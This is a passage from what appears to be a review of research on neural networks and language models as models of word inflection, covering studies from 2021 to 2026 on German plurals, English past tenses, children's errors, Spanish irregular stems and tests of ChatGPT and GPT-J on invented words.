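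Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, did this more thoroughly for German. Their encoder read in one direction only, which is closer to how people hear a word. They also removed attention, so the decoder learned about the noun only from the encoder's final state. They trained five networks on 46,000 nouns. The networks chose the right ending for 92.3 per cent of new nouns, compared with 89.0 per cent for Caleb Belth's program, which builds a tree of rules using Yang's limit on exceptions.

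The networks' two main cues were a noun's gender and its last letters. When Dankers and colleagues changed the gender tag on real nouns to feminine, most of the plurals switched to *-(e)n*. The ending *-er* appeared only with the neuter tag. A table that uses only a noun's gender and final two letters reproduced most of the networks' choices, with F1 scores out of 100 of 96 for *-(e)n*, 79 for *-er* and only 56 for *-s*. F1 combines the share of the table's predictions of an ending that are right with the share of nouns with that ending that the table identifies. Belth's program relies on the same two properties, so a tree of explicit rules and a network without explicit rules can use the same information and give largely the same plurals.

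For *-s*, the networks relied on word length. Nouns that take *-s* are short, averaging eight letters against eleven for all nouns. Dankers and colleagues tested whether the networks were using this difference by adding *See* ("sea"), *Haupt* ("main") or *Lieblings* ("favourite") to the front of real nouns. This leaves the plural ending unchanged, because a German compound takes the plural of its last part. *Auto* has the plural *Autos*, and *Lieblingsauto* has *Lieblingsautos*. The longer the added word, the less often the networks used *-s*. They had learned a real tendency in the dictionary but applied it to compounds, whose plural ending does not depend on length.

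The invented nouns average fewer than five letters, and their shortness explains why the five networks gave them *-s* surprisingly often. The networks also used *-s* more often for nouns that did not rhyme with existing words, as people do. But when Dankers and colleagues trained 95 more networks, this difference was no longer statistically reliable.

Dankers and colleagues also tried to find where the network stores its choice of ending. They trained a simple classifier to predict the ending from the encoder's state after each letter. It could recognise nouns that would get *-(e)n* almost at once, after the gender tag, while the other endings became clear only near the end of the word. Such a classifier might learn the task by itself and not read it off the network, so they ran a control with meaningless labels, on which classifiers scored up to 41. They then used the classifier to change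 the network. For nouns that had received the wrong ending, they paused the network after the last letter and moved its state a small step in the direction that the classifier associated with the right ending:

new state = old state − α × (gradient of the classifier's error)

where α, which they set to 2, fixes the size of the step. This corrected 43 per cent of the errors on nouns that should take *-(e)n*, and between 18 and 25 per cent for *-e*, *-er* and nouns without an ending. For *-s* it corrected only 9 per cent. It rarely produced a different wrong ending, though it sometimes garbled the rest of the word. The classifier had therefore found information that the network actually uses, at least in part, which a high score alone cannot establish.

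### Three verdicts on the transformer

Beser concluded that the transformer was a poor model of speakers, as did Ma and Gao, but a third study called it the best available. All three studies used real English verbs and at least one set of invented words, so their conclusions differ largely because they measured different things.

Beser trained a recurrent network and a transformer on 4,000 English verbs and tested them on 500 more. The transformer was more accurate, at 94 per cent against 80, and 95 per cent of the two networks' answers were identical. The transformer did worse on irregular verbs, at 7.4 per cent against 18.5. These percentages fit a test of 27 irregular verbs, with the transformer getting two right and the recurrent network five, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. For German, Beser trained each type of network 25 times and compared the results with McCurdy's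 speakers. The transformer never produced *-(e)n* for the invented nouns, and only one of the correlations with the speakers was statistically significant.

Beser's Russian test used 63 verbs with a gap, a form that speakers cannot comfortably produce, such as the first person singular of the verb for "to vacuum". Both networks had to output a form for every verb, so Beser checked whether they were less confident about these verbs. The recurrent network's average confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and the transformer's from 0.46 to 0.39, which Beser did not consider a real difference. The training data contained no examples of gaps, so it is not surprising that the networks produced none. But children learn the gaps without anyone pointing them out, which is hard to explain if they always extend the nearest pattern.

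Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, compared five designs on the same English and German data. Four were recurrent networks that read in one direction or both, with or without attention, and the fifth was a transformer. The researchers trained each design ten times and averaged the probability the ten runs gave to each form that people had rated, rather than collecting the networks' answers. Longer forms get lower probabilities because more steps are multiplied together, so they took the k-th root for a form with k sounds. A five-sound form whose sounds each have a probability of 0.9 therefore scores 0.9 instead of 0.59.

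The table shows how well each model did on new English verbs and how its scores ranked against people's ratings of invented words. The German figure is an average over the five endings.

| Model | New regular verbs correct | New irregular verbs correct | Ratings: regular | Ratings: irregular | Ratings: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.2% | 11.0% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Both directions, attention | 97.5% | 9.1% | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
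| One direction, attention | 96.5% | 20.0% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Both directions, no attention | 82.7% | 7.6% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| One direction, no attention | 77.7% | 10.5% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Rule learner | 99.7% | 38.0% | 0.50 | 0.49 | – |

By this measure the transformer beats the rule learner, but none of the recurrent networks do. Results depend heavily on the set-up. Here, on Albright and Hayes's longer list, the rule learner got 38 per cent of new irregular verbs right, but in Kirov and Cotterell's test it got none.

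Accuracy was almost unrelated to agreement with people's ratings, with a correlation of −0.17 across all 35 combinations of a network and a type of inflection. Attention greatly improved accuracy, but networks without it agreed slightly better with people on which irregular English forms to produce.

The transformer's favorable result also depends on using ratings. Its probabilities for the German *-(e)n* plurals correlated at 0.48 with speakers' ratings but only at 0.11 with what speakers wrote. Wiemerslage and colleagues found that the transformer still overused *-e* in the plurals it produced, especially for nouns that don't rhyme with any existing word. It did produce *-(e)n* second most often, as people did, unlike any of the recurrent networks and unlike Beser's transformer, which had trained on about half as many nouns. Wiemerslage and colleagues concluded that the transformer is the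 better account of people's behavior but not yet a close one.

The results may also depend on whether a network is trained on sounds or letters. The English studies used phonetic transcriptions, and Kirov and Cotterell had to retrain their network because Albright and Hayes had transcribed the verbs differently. The German studies used letters. Dankers and colleagues suspect that a network trained on letters may confuse the ending *-e* with the *e* in *-en* and *-er*, which might help explain why *-e* spread so easily. They did not test this by training the same network on sounds.

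### Starting from meaning

All these networks turn one form of a word into another. In *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning*, Maria Heitmeier, Yu-Ying Chuang and Harald Baayen question whether speakers ever do that. They trace the idea to grammars for language learners, who need to know how to get from *Hund* to *Hunde*. A native speaker who wants to talk about several dogs starts from a meaning and can go straight to the word that expresses it, while a listener goes from the word to its meaning.

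Their model has one set of connections from form to meaning and another from meaning to form, with no hidden layer. A word's form is a row of ones and zeros that records which small pieces the word contains. Its meaning is a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word occurs in text, as in a language model. The meaning of *Hunde* is the sum of the numbers for "dog" and "plural", so (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.1) would give (0.7, 0.6). The model does not represent stems or endings. Its weights are those that best link forms to meanings and meanings to forms, found by multiple regression, a standard statistical method. Since there are no layers to choose, the results depend on how the researcher represents form and meaning.

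Because it includes meaning, the model can distinguish *ring* from *wring*, which the others treat as the same input. It can also handle German case endings, which the others leave out, such as the final *-n* in *den Kindern* ("to the children"), where the plural is *Kinder*. Researchers can also choose whether word frequency affects the model. The exact solution of the regression describes a learner at the end of all learning, so to show that common words are easier, the weights have to change a little after each encounter with a word.

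Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen report that the model's memory for known nouns is excellent but that it is much less accurate on new ones. They consider this appropriate because German speakers disagree widely about the plurals of invented nouns. But low accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model behaves like speakers, since it can be uncertain in ways that no speaker is. The network without attention in Wiemerslage's study also did poorly on new German nouns, and it agreed with speakers least of all.

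## 2023–2026: Networks trained on child-sized vocabularies

Children start to say *goed* and *feeled* when they know a few hundred verbs. The networks studied from 2018 to 2022 learned from far more words, over 3,000 verbs in Kirov and Cotterell's study and 46,000 nouns in Dankers and colleagues' study. From 2022, a group around the linguists Jordan Kodner and Sarah Payne gave networks vocabularies closer to a child's and compared their errors with children's.

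*Morphological Generalization by Children & Computers* (Payne, 2024) reports that, in the languages researchers have compared, two-year-olds know between 200 and 500 words and three-year-olds fewer than 1,000. About half of these early words are nouns and a quarter are verbs, so a typical three-year-old knows at most about 250 verbs. Children also hear few forms of each word. Payne estimates that a child would have to encounter more than 15,000 words before hearing 3,500 of them in every possible form. Children learn common words first, whereas a random sample from a dictionary consists mostly of rare ones. Because so many common English verbs are irregular, a child's early vocabulary has a larger share of irregular verbs than such a sample.

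### Choosing the training words

For a competition between inflection programs, Kodner and Khalifa (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, took English verbs and German nouns from transcripts of adults talking to children. They tested the programs on real words missing from the training list instead of invented words, because adults seem to treat invented words as a game that calls for clever analogies. The adults in Berko's study may have done this when they gave *glang* or *glung* for *gling*. The three neural systems all overregularized, as children do, but they also over-irregularized and produced nonsense.

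Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, then ran a more controlled study of English past tenses, German plurals and Arabic plurals. For each language they did the following:

1. They drew 100 words at random, with common words more likely to come up.
2. They added 100 more in the same way, and so on, up to 1,000 words for English and Arabic and 600 for German.
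3. They drew about 500 to 600 test words from what was left, which was mostly less common words.
4. They trained each model on each list and asked it to inflect the test words.
5. They repeated all this with five different random draws, and did the same again with every word equally likely to come up.

They compared a transformer with two versions of a transducer, a network that turns one word into another through a series of small edits, such as copying a letter. They also included a simple non-neural program that collects the changes in the training words and applies the most common one.

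Their largest English list, with 1,000 verbs, is still not child-sized, because a three-year-old knows only about 1,000 words of all kinds. The lists of 200 to 400 verbs are closer to the vocabulary of a child who has just begun to overregularize.

### Accuracy with few words

The models did better when every word was equally likely to enter the training list, especially when the list was short. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

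| | Every word equally likely | Common words more likely |
|---|---|---|
| All models, languages and list sizes | 67.2 | 65.2 |
| All models, English, 100 words | 66.3 | 59.5 |
| Transformer, all languages, 100 words | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Transformer, all languages, 300 words | 42.7 | 30.3 |

So the usual way of choosing training words has inflated these models' scores, but by only two points on average. More strikingly, the transformer got only about one answer in thirteen right after training on 100 common words. The other three models did much better. They must have averaged over 70 per cent in English, even if all the transformer's correct answers were in that language.

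The results also depended on which words were drawn. The best and worst of the five draws differed by about five percentage points on average in English and about six in Arabic. Kodner and colleagues consider this a weakness in a model of children, who all hear different words but develop in similar ways.

### Errors compared with children's

According to Kodner and Khalifa's summary of earlier research, English-speaking children overregularize 8 to 10 per cent of the time and over-irregularize (*bite/bote*) less than 0.2 per cent of the time, a ratio of at least 40 to 1. With the lower median overregularization rate of 2.5 per cent from Marcus and colleagues, the ratio would still be more than 12 to 1.

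After training on 1,000 verbs, the two transducers made only overregularization and over-irregularization errors. They overregularized more often, but the gap was well short of the tenfold or greater difference that Kodner and colleagues expect from children. Most of the transformer's errors were over-irregularizations or forms no speaker would use, such as *correspood* for *corresponded*.

The two ratios are not strictly comparable. The children's figures come from everyday speech, where irregular verbs are very common. The networks inflected each test verb once, and most uncommon verbs are regular, so they had far more chances to over-irregularize than to overregularize. A fairer comparison would count errors on regular and irregular verbs separately, though the difference in counting does not explain errors like *correspood*.

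Kodner and colleagues also tested whether their networks, like children, reach a point where they discover *-ed* and begin to overuse it. The better transducer made more errors at 300 verbs than at neighbouring vocabulary sizes, but the extra errors were over-irregularizations rather than overuse of *-ed*. This evidence is thin, because they sorted the errors from only one of the five random draws, and with 554 test verbs and an error rate below 8 per cent, each point on the curve rests on fewer than 45 errors.

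The match with children's errors was worst in Arabic. Some Arabic nouns add an ending in the plural, usually *-āt* for feminine nouns and *-ūn* for masculine ones. Others change internally, as in *kitāb/kutub* ("book/books"), and follow about 30 patterns. Children learning Palestinian Arabic overuse *-āt* for a time, both on masculine nouns and on nouns that should change internally. The transducer sometimes added an ending to a noun that should change internally, as children do. More often it chose the wrong internal change, or changed a noun that needed an ending, and children rarely make either error. When it confused the two endings, it wrongly used *-āt* 32 times and *-ūn* 20 times, whereas children seldom overuse *-ūn*. However, no suitable transcripts of speech to children existed, so the networks learned from written Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks as a first language.

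The German results were better. With 100 training nouns, the transducer overused *-(e)n*. With more, it mainly overused *-e*, and at 300 to 400 nouns it also overused *-s*. Kodner and colleagues call this roughly the order expected from children, although the error rate was too high. The match is looser than they suggest, because German children overuse *-(e)n* most.

Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) added an encoder–decoder network in a longer version of the study, *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*. They argue that much of the disagreement about how well networks model children comes from inconsistent training and testing.

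### Three failings, and whether all networks share them

Payne and Kodner (2026), in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, argue that networks have become much more accurate since the 1980s but still have three of the faults that critics found then. The networks generalize poorly when trained on only a few forms of each word, they over-irregularize too often, and they do not follow the course of children's learning. Because these faults have persisted through so many changes of design, Payne and Kodner suggest that they are "innate" to this class of model.

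The evidence for over-irregularization covers the most network designs. Payne and Kodner cite Corkery and colleagues' finding that pooled recurrent networks gave invented verbs irregular forms too often. They also cite the errors of Kodner's transformer and transducers, and a 2019 study by Kyle Gorman and colleagues in which two other networks made "silly" errors, like the 1986 network's *membled*, in 11 of 12 languages. In English, however, the transducers mostly overregularized, so the degree of over-irregularization varies with the design.

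The evidence that networks need large training sets is weaker. Payne and Kodner list training sets that grew from 420 verbs in 1986 to 46,000 nouns in 2021, but researchers' use of large sets does not show that networks need them. The transformer evidently did need more than 300 words. The transducers managed with fewer, and Payne herself called their accuracy good for such small vocabularies. The English, German and Arabic tests also did not examine what happens when a learner has met only some forms of a word, since each word had just one form to learn.

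Payne and Kodner rely on two kinds of test for their claims about the course of learning. In 2021, Caleb Belth and colleagues trained Kirov and Cotterell's network on steadily longer lists of verbs and found no period of increased overregularization. Kodner's networks showed none in English or Arabic either. But the U-shape in children consists of errors on verbs they have already used correctly, and Kodner's test words never appeared in the training lists, so the tests could not show a network losing a form it had learned. Each point on the learning curve also came from a separately trained network, and Kodner and Khalifa acknowledge that a model that learns continuously might resemble a child more closely. Marchman and Plunkett's networks, which did learn continuously, often got a verb right, then wrong, then right again.

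Payne contrasts the networks with Belth's rule-building program, which uses Yang's limit on how many exceptions a rule can have. Suppose the program has 11 verb forms, of which five end in *-ed*, four end in *-s* and two, *ate* and *thought*, have neither ending. A rule adding *-ed* to everything would have six exceptions, but the limit for 11 forms is 4.6. So the program separates the seven past tenses from the four *-s* forms. Among the past tenses, *-ed* has only two exceptions, which is under the limit of 3.6, so the program adopts the rule. It applies the rule to irregular verbs until it has memorized their past tenses. When trained on 1,000 English forms, the program overregularized and its accuracy dipped, as children's does.

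This shows that a small vocabulary contains enough information to produce the dip. The program rarely over-irregularizes, which is less surprising because its designers gave it a rule for all verbs without a memorised exception, whereas the networks have to learn from examples how far to extend each pattern.

### A language model that reads whole sentences

The networks that Payne and Kodner discuss are also all trained to take a word and produce another form of it, so their faults could come from this task as well as from the networks. Children, by contrast, hear sentences and have to work out for themselves that *went* belongs with *go*.

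In *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, which learn by predicting text, on about 5 million words of American adults' speech to children, arranged by the children's age. Their main models were two small versions of GPT that read one letter at a time and predicted the next. For comparison, they trained some models on Wikipedia, and they also tested BabyBERTa, which fills in missing parts of a sentence.

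To test the models, they wrote 1,000 sets of sentences like "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article", and checked which sentence in each set a model gave the highest probability. At each stage they tested only verbs whose basic and past forms had both already appeared in the training text. Unlike Kodner's test, this test could detect when a model lost a form it had learned.

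Averaged over all verbs, the letter-by-letter models favoured the correct form less often for a time and then recovered, but the curve did not look like a child's. In nearly every case it began at about 50 per cent or lower, and it ended near chance. The curve was more childlike for six verbs that end in *t* or *d* in the past tense after losing a consonant, *bring*, *buy*, *catch*, *teach*, *have* and *make*. For these, the models trained on speech to children went through the following stages:

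- up to about 1,000 training steps, they favoured forms like *maked*;
- from 1,000 to 2,000 steps, they favoured the correct forms;
- from 2,000 to 4,000 steps, they favoured the overregularized forms again;
- after 4,000 steps, they gradually returned to the correct forms.

The last three stages match the traditional account of children's learning, but the opening stage has no counterpart in children. Seven of the 65 verbs showed a U-shape and ended with high accuracy: *lose*, *have*, *make*, *read*, *break*, *wake* and *come*. Their past tenses differ from the basic forms by only a few letters, and Haga and colleagues suspect that this is a result of training on letters instead of sounds. A verb's frequency in the training text had only a moderate effect, with a correlation of 0.42, whereas frequency matters a great deal for children.

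The models also did not follow children's shift from errors like *goed* towards errors like *wented*. The GPT models favoured *writed* over *wroted* throughout. BabyBERTa did make the shift when trained on Wikipedia, but its learning curve was not childlike.

Haga and colleagues conclude that their model resembles children more than Kirov and Cotterell's did, whose answers for some verbs only alternated between right and wrong during training. However, the resemblance holds for only one group of verbs. The result does count against the claim that networks never show a dip in accuracy like children's, although these models learned the past tense so poorly that they are a doubtful model of any speaker. The test may be partly to blame. "John writed this article" has no word like *yesterday* to call for a past tense, so a model may favour *writed* simply because the letters of *write* appeared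 so often in its training data.

### When children leave off the ending

Before children overregularize much, they often leave off the past-tense ending, and the same child may use both *drop* and *dropped* for the past tense. Kodner's networks could not easily go through this stage, because every training example paired the label "past tense" with a correct past-tense form.

One theory is that children know *-ed* but sometimes omit it, and another is that their grammar allows the bare form as a past tense. Barak, Harmon and colleagues (2023), in *When Children’s Production Deviates From Observed Input*, proposed a third explanation, in which children are still learning what each form means. Their model is not a neural network. It starts with simple grammar rules, such as one that makes a verb out of a stem, an ending and a tense, and it can store combinations that often occur together, such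 as *-ed* with "past". When the model processes a new verb form, the probability of reusing a stored piece is

(n − a) / (N + b)

where n is how often the model has used that piece and N is the total number of uses so far. The probability of creating a new piece is

(aK + b) / (N + b)

where K is the number of different pieces, and a and b control how readily the model adds more. With a at 0.5 and b at 1, and with three pieces used ten times in all, a piece used six times has a probability of 5.5/11, or 0.50, and a new piece has 2.5/11, or 0.23. Pieces that are already common therefore tend to become more common.

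In English speech to children, bare forms are very frequent, and only about a quarter of past-tense verbs end in *-ed*. The model therefore stored the bare form early and took longer to link *-ed* to the past. It sometimes produced *drop* to express the past, although nothing in its input justified this, before it settled on *dropped*. Like children, it could interpret *-ed* before it could reliably produce it. Two versions of the model did not reproduce the bare-form stage: one started with the link between ending and tense built in, and the other treated the verb and its ending as a single unit.

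Barak and colleagues explain both stages with one learning mechanism. However, their model has explicit rules and a store of memorised pieces, so it is not a single-mechanism account in the sense used in the past-tense debate. Its main lesson for network research is that some childlike errors appear only if the learner has to discover which form expresses the past.

### An irregular pattern in Spanish

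English, German and Arabic all have endings that speakers add to new words, but Spanish has a pattern that people may hardly extend at all. In the ordinary present tense, the verb *poner* ("to put") has the stem *pon-* in most forms, such as *pones* ("you put"), but *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put"). It also has *pong-* in all six forms of the present subjunctive, such as *pongas*, which Spanish uses after expressions like "it is necessary that". Linguists call this pattern L-shaped because of the cells it fills in a table of the verb's forms. About 7 per cent of Spanish verbs follow it, and neither sound nor meaning explains why "I put" should share a stem with the subjunctive.

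In 2015 Andrew Nevins and colleagues tested whether 107 Spanish speakers would extend the L-shaped pattern to invented verbs. For example, participants read that "you" *llutes* with one hand but "I" *lluso* with either, and then filled in the subjunctive "you" form. The pattern requires the stem of *lluso*, giving *llusas*. Participants followed the pattern in only 33 per cent of their answers.

In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) gave the same verbs to transformers they had trained for a 2025 study. They used 12 networks for each of three training mixtures, in which 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the verbs were L-shaped. A positive value in the last row means more regular answers than L-shaped ones.

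| | People | 10% L-shaped | 50% L-shaped | 90% L-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word fits the pattern | 21.6% | 20.8% | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| Stem fits the pattern | 32.6% | 49.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Logarithm of regular to L-shaped answers | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.29 |

A value of 0.62 means nearly two regular answers for each L-shaped one, while the networks were split about evenly or favoured the L-shaped stem. No mixture predicted which invented verbs people would find most suitable for the pattern. The highest correlation was 0.25, for the realistic 10 per cent mixture, and it was not statistically significant.

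Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues say that the networks' preference for the irregular stem grew with its share of the training data. The evidence is mixed. The last row of the table, which averages over networks, changes only at 90 per cent. When they averaged over verbs instead, the values were −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02, with no such growth. They also found that networks trained on the 10 and 50 per cent mixtures used the L-shaped stem more for invented verbs that resembled real L-shaped ones, whereas people did not. But they had only about 750 answers from people, against some 8,000 from the networks for each mixture, so they could have missed a small effect in people.

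The same group also compared five transformer designs in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026). They trained each design on only 232 verbs at a time, but with many forms of each verb. In two designs, the codes that mark each symbol's position in the input also covered grammatical labels such as "subjunctive, second person singular". The other three gave all labels the same position, since the order of the labels carries no information.

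In tests on real verbs, when 10 per cent of the training verbs were L-shaped, the designs with a fixed position for labels got 55 to 58 per cent of the L-shaped verb forms right, against 37 and 10 per cent for the other two. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues infer that heavy dependence on frequency is a property of the plain transformer, not of neural inflection models in general. The result also calls for caution about Payne and Kodner's argument, because a fault shared by several designs may not appear in the next one.

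But none of the network designs behaved like the speakers when given invented verbs. The table shows how often each used the L-shaped stem, again with L-shaped verbs making up 10 per cent of the training verbs.

| | "I" form, as in *pongo* | Subjunctive forms, as in *pongas* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 27–29% |
| Labels with ordinary positions | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Labels with a fixed position | 0–4% | 79–88% |

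The network designs that had learned the real verbs best used one stem for the subjunctive and the other for everything else. Spanish does not follow this pattern, and speakers lean slightly the other way. The overall averages hide this difference, because these designs used the L-shaped stem in 43 to 44 per cent of their answers, not far from people's 33 per cent.

The invented verbs switch between consonants that no Spanish verb alternates, such as the *s* in *lluso* and the *t* in *llutes*. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues accept that the networks may have failed because these changes were unfamiliar, not because they had failed to learn the pattern. But the speakers faced the same changes and did not tie the stem to the subjunctive.

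## 2023–2026: Large language models and what behaviour reveals about mechanism

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting text and don't need lists of verbs and their past tenses. They train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A real form like *sang* may occur many thousands of times in that text, so a model that writes it correctly may only have memorised it. Invented words, which Berko used to test children, avoid this problem for models too.

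### ChatGPT in four languages

In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) tested a June 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613). They made 50 English verbs by changing one or two letters in irregular verbs, then asked the model to fill the gap in sentences like "They wug all the time. In fact, they ___ just yesterday." They ran similar tests on German plurals, Tamil past tenses and a Turkish noun ending. Native speakers inflected the same words, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the five that speakers gave most often. Turkish words had only one possible form.

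| | English | German | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, full sentence and no examples | 58% | 86% | 0% | 28% |
| ChatGPT, best type of prompt | 83% | 89% | 43% | 59% |
| Average speaker, compared with the others | 88% | 88% | 44% | – |
| Best program trained for the task | 100% | 94% | 63% | 68% |

The program that scored 100 per cent in English just collects endings from its training words and applies the longest one that matches. The speakers' favourite answer was the regular form for all 50 verbs, so always adding *-ed* would also have scored 100 per cent. Even with the best prompt, ChatGPT got about one verb in six wrong.

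Many of ChatGPT's errors were real words. It gave *did* as the past tense of *dedo*, *blushed* for *blus* and *fried* for *fride*, and in German it gave *Ozeane* ("oceans") as the plural of *Ozeak*. Each is a correctly inflected form of a different word. Weissweiler and colleagues doubt that ChatGPT applies a rule to a stem. They think it generates a word that fits the meaning the prompt asks for, and produces a common word if one has a similar spelling. Pinker and Prince had made a related complaint about the 1986 network, which had no way to keep a verb intact while adding an ending.

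When forming German plurals, ChatGPT used *-s* 79 times and *-(e)n* 77 times where speakers preferred *-e*. Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that the model overuses the endings people most readily extend to new words. The prompts may also have contributed, because they included one real noun for each major plural type, making the rare *-s* look as common as the others.

Another possible obstacle is the way language models divide text into pieces called tokens. Weissweiler and colleagues found no significant difference between invented words that ChatGPT split into few tokens and those it split into many. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely*, found a more specific problem. A model's vocabulary marks whether a token starts a word or comes inside one, so *likely* on its own and the *likely* in *unlikely* can be unrelated tokens. This makes it harder for models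 to build some new words from a stem and an added part, although the largest models partly overcome the problem.

### Six models in 2025

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tested six language models and 40 speakers of each of four languages on the plurals of 30 invented nouns per language. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT. BERT, a much older model, scored close to zero in all four languages. The other five did not differ significantly from people overall, and they outperformed people in English.

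The researchers also wanted to know why accuracy varies between languages. Models may do worse on languages with complicated grammar, or on languages with little text. The number of speakers is a rough measure of how much text a language has.

| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | People's accuracy | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
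| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its complexity did. This is weak evidence because the study covered only four languages. Both explanations predict higher accuracy in English and Spanish than in Greek and Catalan, and they disagree only about the order of the last two. The models did better in Greek than in Catalan, as the number of speakers predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also note that Catalan has a stronger presence online than its number of speakers suggests, so the number of speakers may be a poor measure of training text in this comparison. An earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six languages found that complexity was the better predictor.

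The high scores are also weak evidence that the models apply rules. The researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one, as in *bocket*, *capkin* and *rospital*, so a model could get *bockets* right by applying a rule or by copying *pockets*. Words like *ploamph*, which resemble no real word, would be a harder test. The scoring also counted some of the most interesting answers as errors. Both people and models sometimes gave *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*, presumably because of *fungus/fungi*.

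### The rule learner and the analogy model again

To tell a rule from analogy, researchers need words for which the two predict different forms. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, found such words among nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives ending in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*) and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but among adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous*, some take *-ity* and others take *-ness*.

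They tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, because its training text is public. They could therefore train Albright and Hayes's rule learner and the Generalized Context Model, which works by analogy, on adjectives and nouns from that text. They trained one version of each on types and another on tokens. They then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and took GPT-J's answer to be whichever noun it gave the higher probability. Albright and Hayes had made the same comparison in 2003 to explain the answers of human participants.

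The two learners gave identical answers for adjectives ending in *-able* and *-ish*, so those adjectives do not distinguish between them. For the other adjectives, the table shows how often each learner agreed with GPT-J and with the majority of 22 English speakers.

| | Agrees with GPT-J: *-ive* | Agrees with GPT-J: *-ous* | Agrees with people: *-ive* | Agrees with people: *-ous* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
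| Rule learner, types | 65.8% | 65.7% | 72% | 56% |
| Rule learner, tokens | 66.2% | 61.3% | 68% | 52% |
| Analogy, types | 62.2% | 61.0% | 76% | 64% |
| Analogy, tokens | 68.8% | 70.3% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44% | 40% |

The analogy model that counts tokens matches GPT-J best. The invented adjective *pepulative* shows why. Among real adjectives in *-lative*, 88 form a noun with *-ity* and only 27 with *-ness*, so a count of types favours *pepulativity*. But *manipulative* closely resembles *pepulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for *manipulativity*. A count of tokens therefore favours *pepulativeness*, which GPT-J chose.

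Guessing would match GPT-J about half the time, so even the best model leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained. That model's lead over the rule learner that counts tokens was significant for *-ous* but not for *-ive*.

A second experiment used real words to test a prediction familiar from the past-tense debate. If a rule makes *selfishness* each time it is needed, the model's confidence in the word should not depend on how often it has occurred. Ullman had tested the same prediction on people's ratings of past tenses. Hofmann and colleagues compared nouns that occurred at most ten times in the training text with nouns that occurred more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns in every class of adjective, even the most regular. The effect was largest in the classes where *-ity* and *-ness* compete most.

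The 2024 preprint of the study, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, lists the rules that this result is meant to rule out, such as "add *-ness* after *-ed*, *-ing*, *-ish* or *-less*". Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules for any of these classes. But the experiment shows only that GPT-J stores something about words it has encountered. Pinker and Ullman allow people to store regular forms too, and a model could store *selfishness* while still using a rule to produce *friquishness*. The result is therefore evidence against a theory in which words formed by rule are not stored, and less clearly against the use of rules for new words.

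The version of the analogy model that counts types agreed best with people's answers, while both language models agreed with them less often than any of the simpler models did. This suggests that a person who has read *manipulativeness* a thousand times still counts it as one example, whereas a language model gives it more weight each time. But the differences are small. With 50 adjectives per ending, the four-point lead for *-ive* amounts to two words.

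People rate a rare word like *precancellation* as more familiar if they recognise its parts. GPT-J showed no such effect among 2,835 rare words, and gave words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities. In *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert* (Ravindran, 2025), Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, said that language models probably need so much training data partly because they lack a human-like mental dictionary.

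This weakness may come from training on running text, since Marchman and Plunkett's small networks and Ma and Gao's transformers did respond to types.

### What a good fit is worth

The study compares two explanations of GPT-J's behaviour and finds that one predicts it somewhat better. Identifying GPT-J's mechanism is harder, because a third explanation might predict the behaviour better still. The same difficulty affects nearly every model in the past-tense debate.

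Different mechanisms can produce the same output. The rule learner and the analogy model agreed on all 100 invented adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, so no number of similar examples would show which one a speaker resembles. In 2023 Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin used formal logic to examine how researchers reason from networks to minds. If people inflect verbs as they would if they worked like a particular network, it doesn't follow that they do work like it, though researchers commonly reason this way. Similarly, a clock's ticking doesn't show that it runs on a spring.

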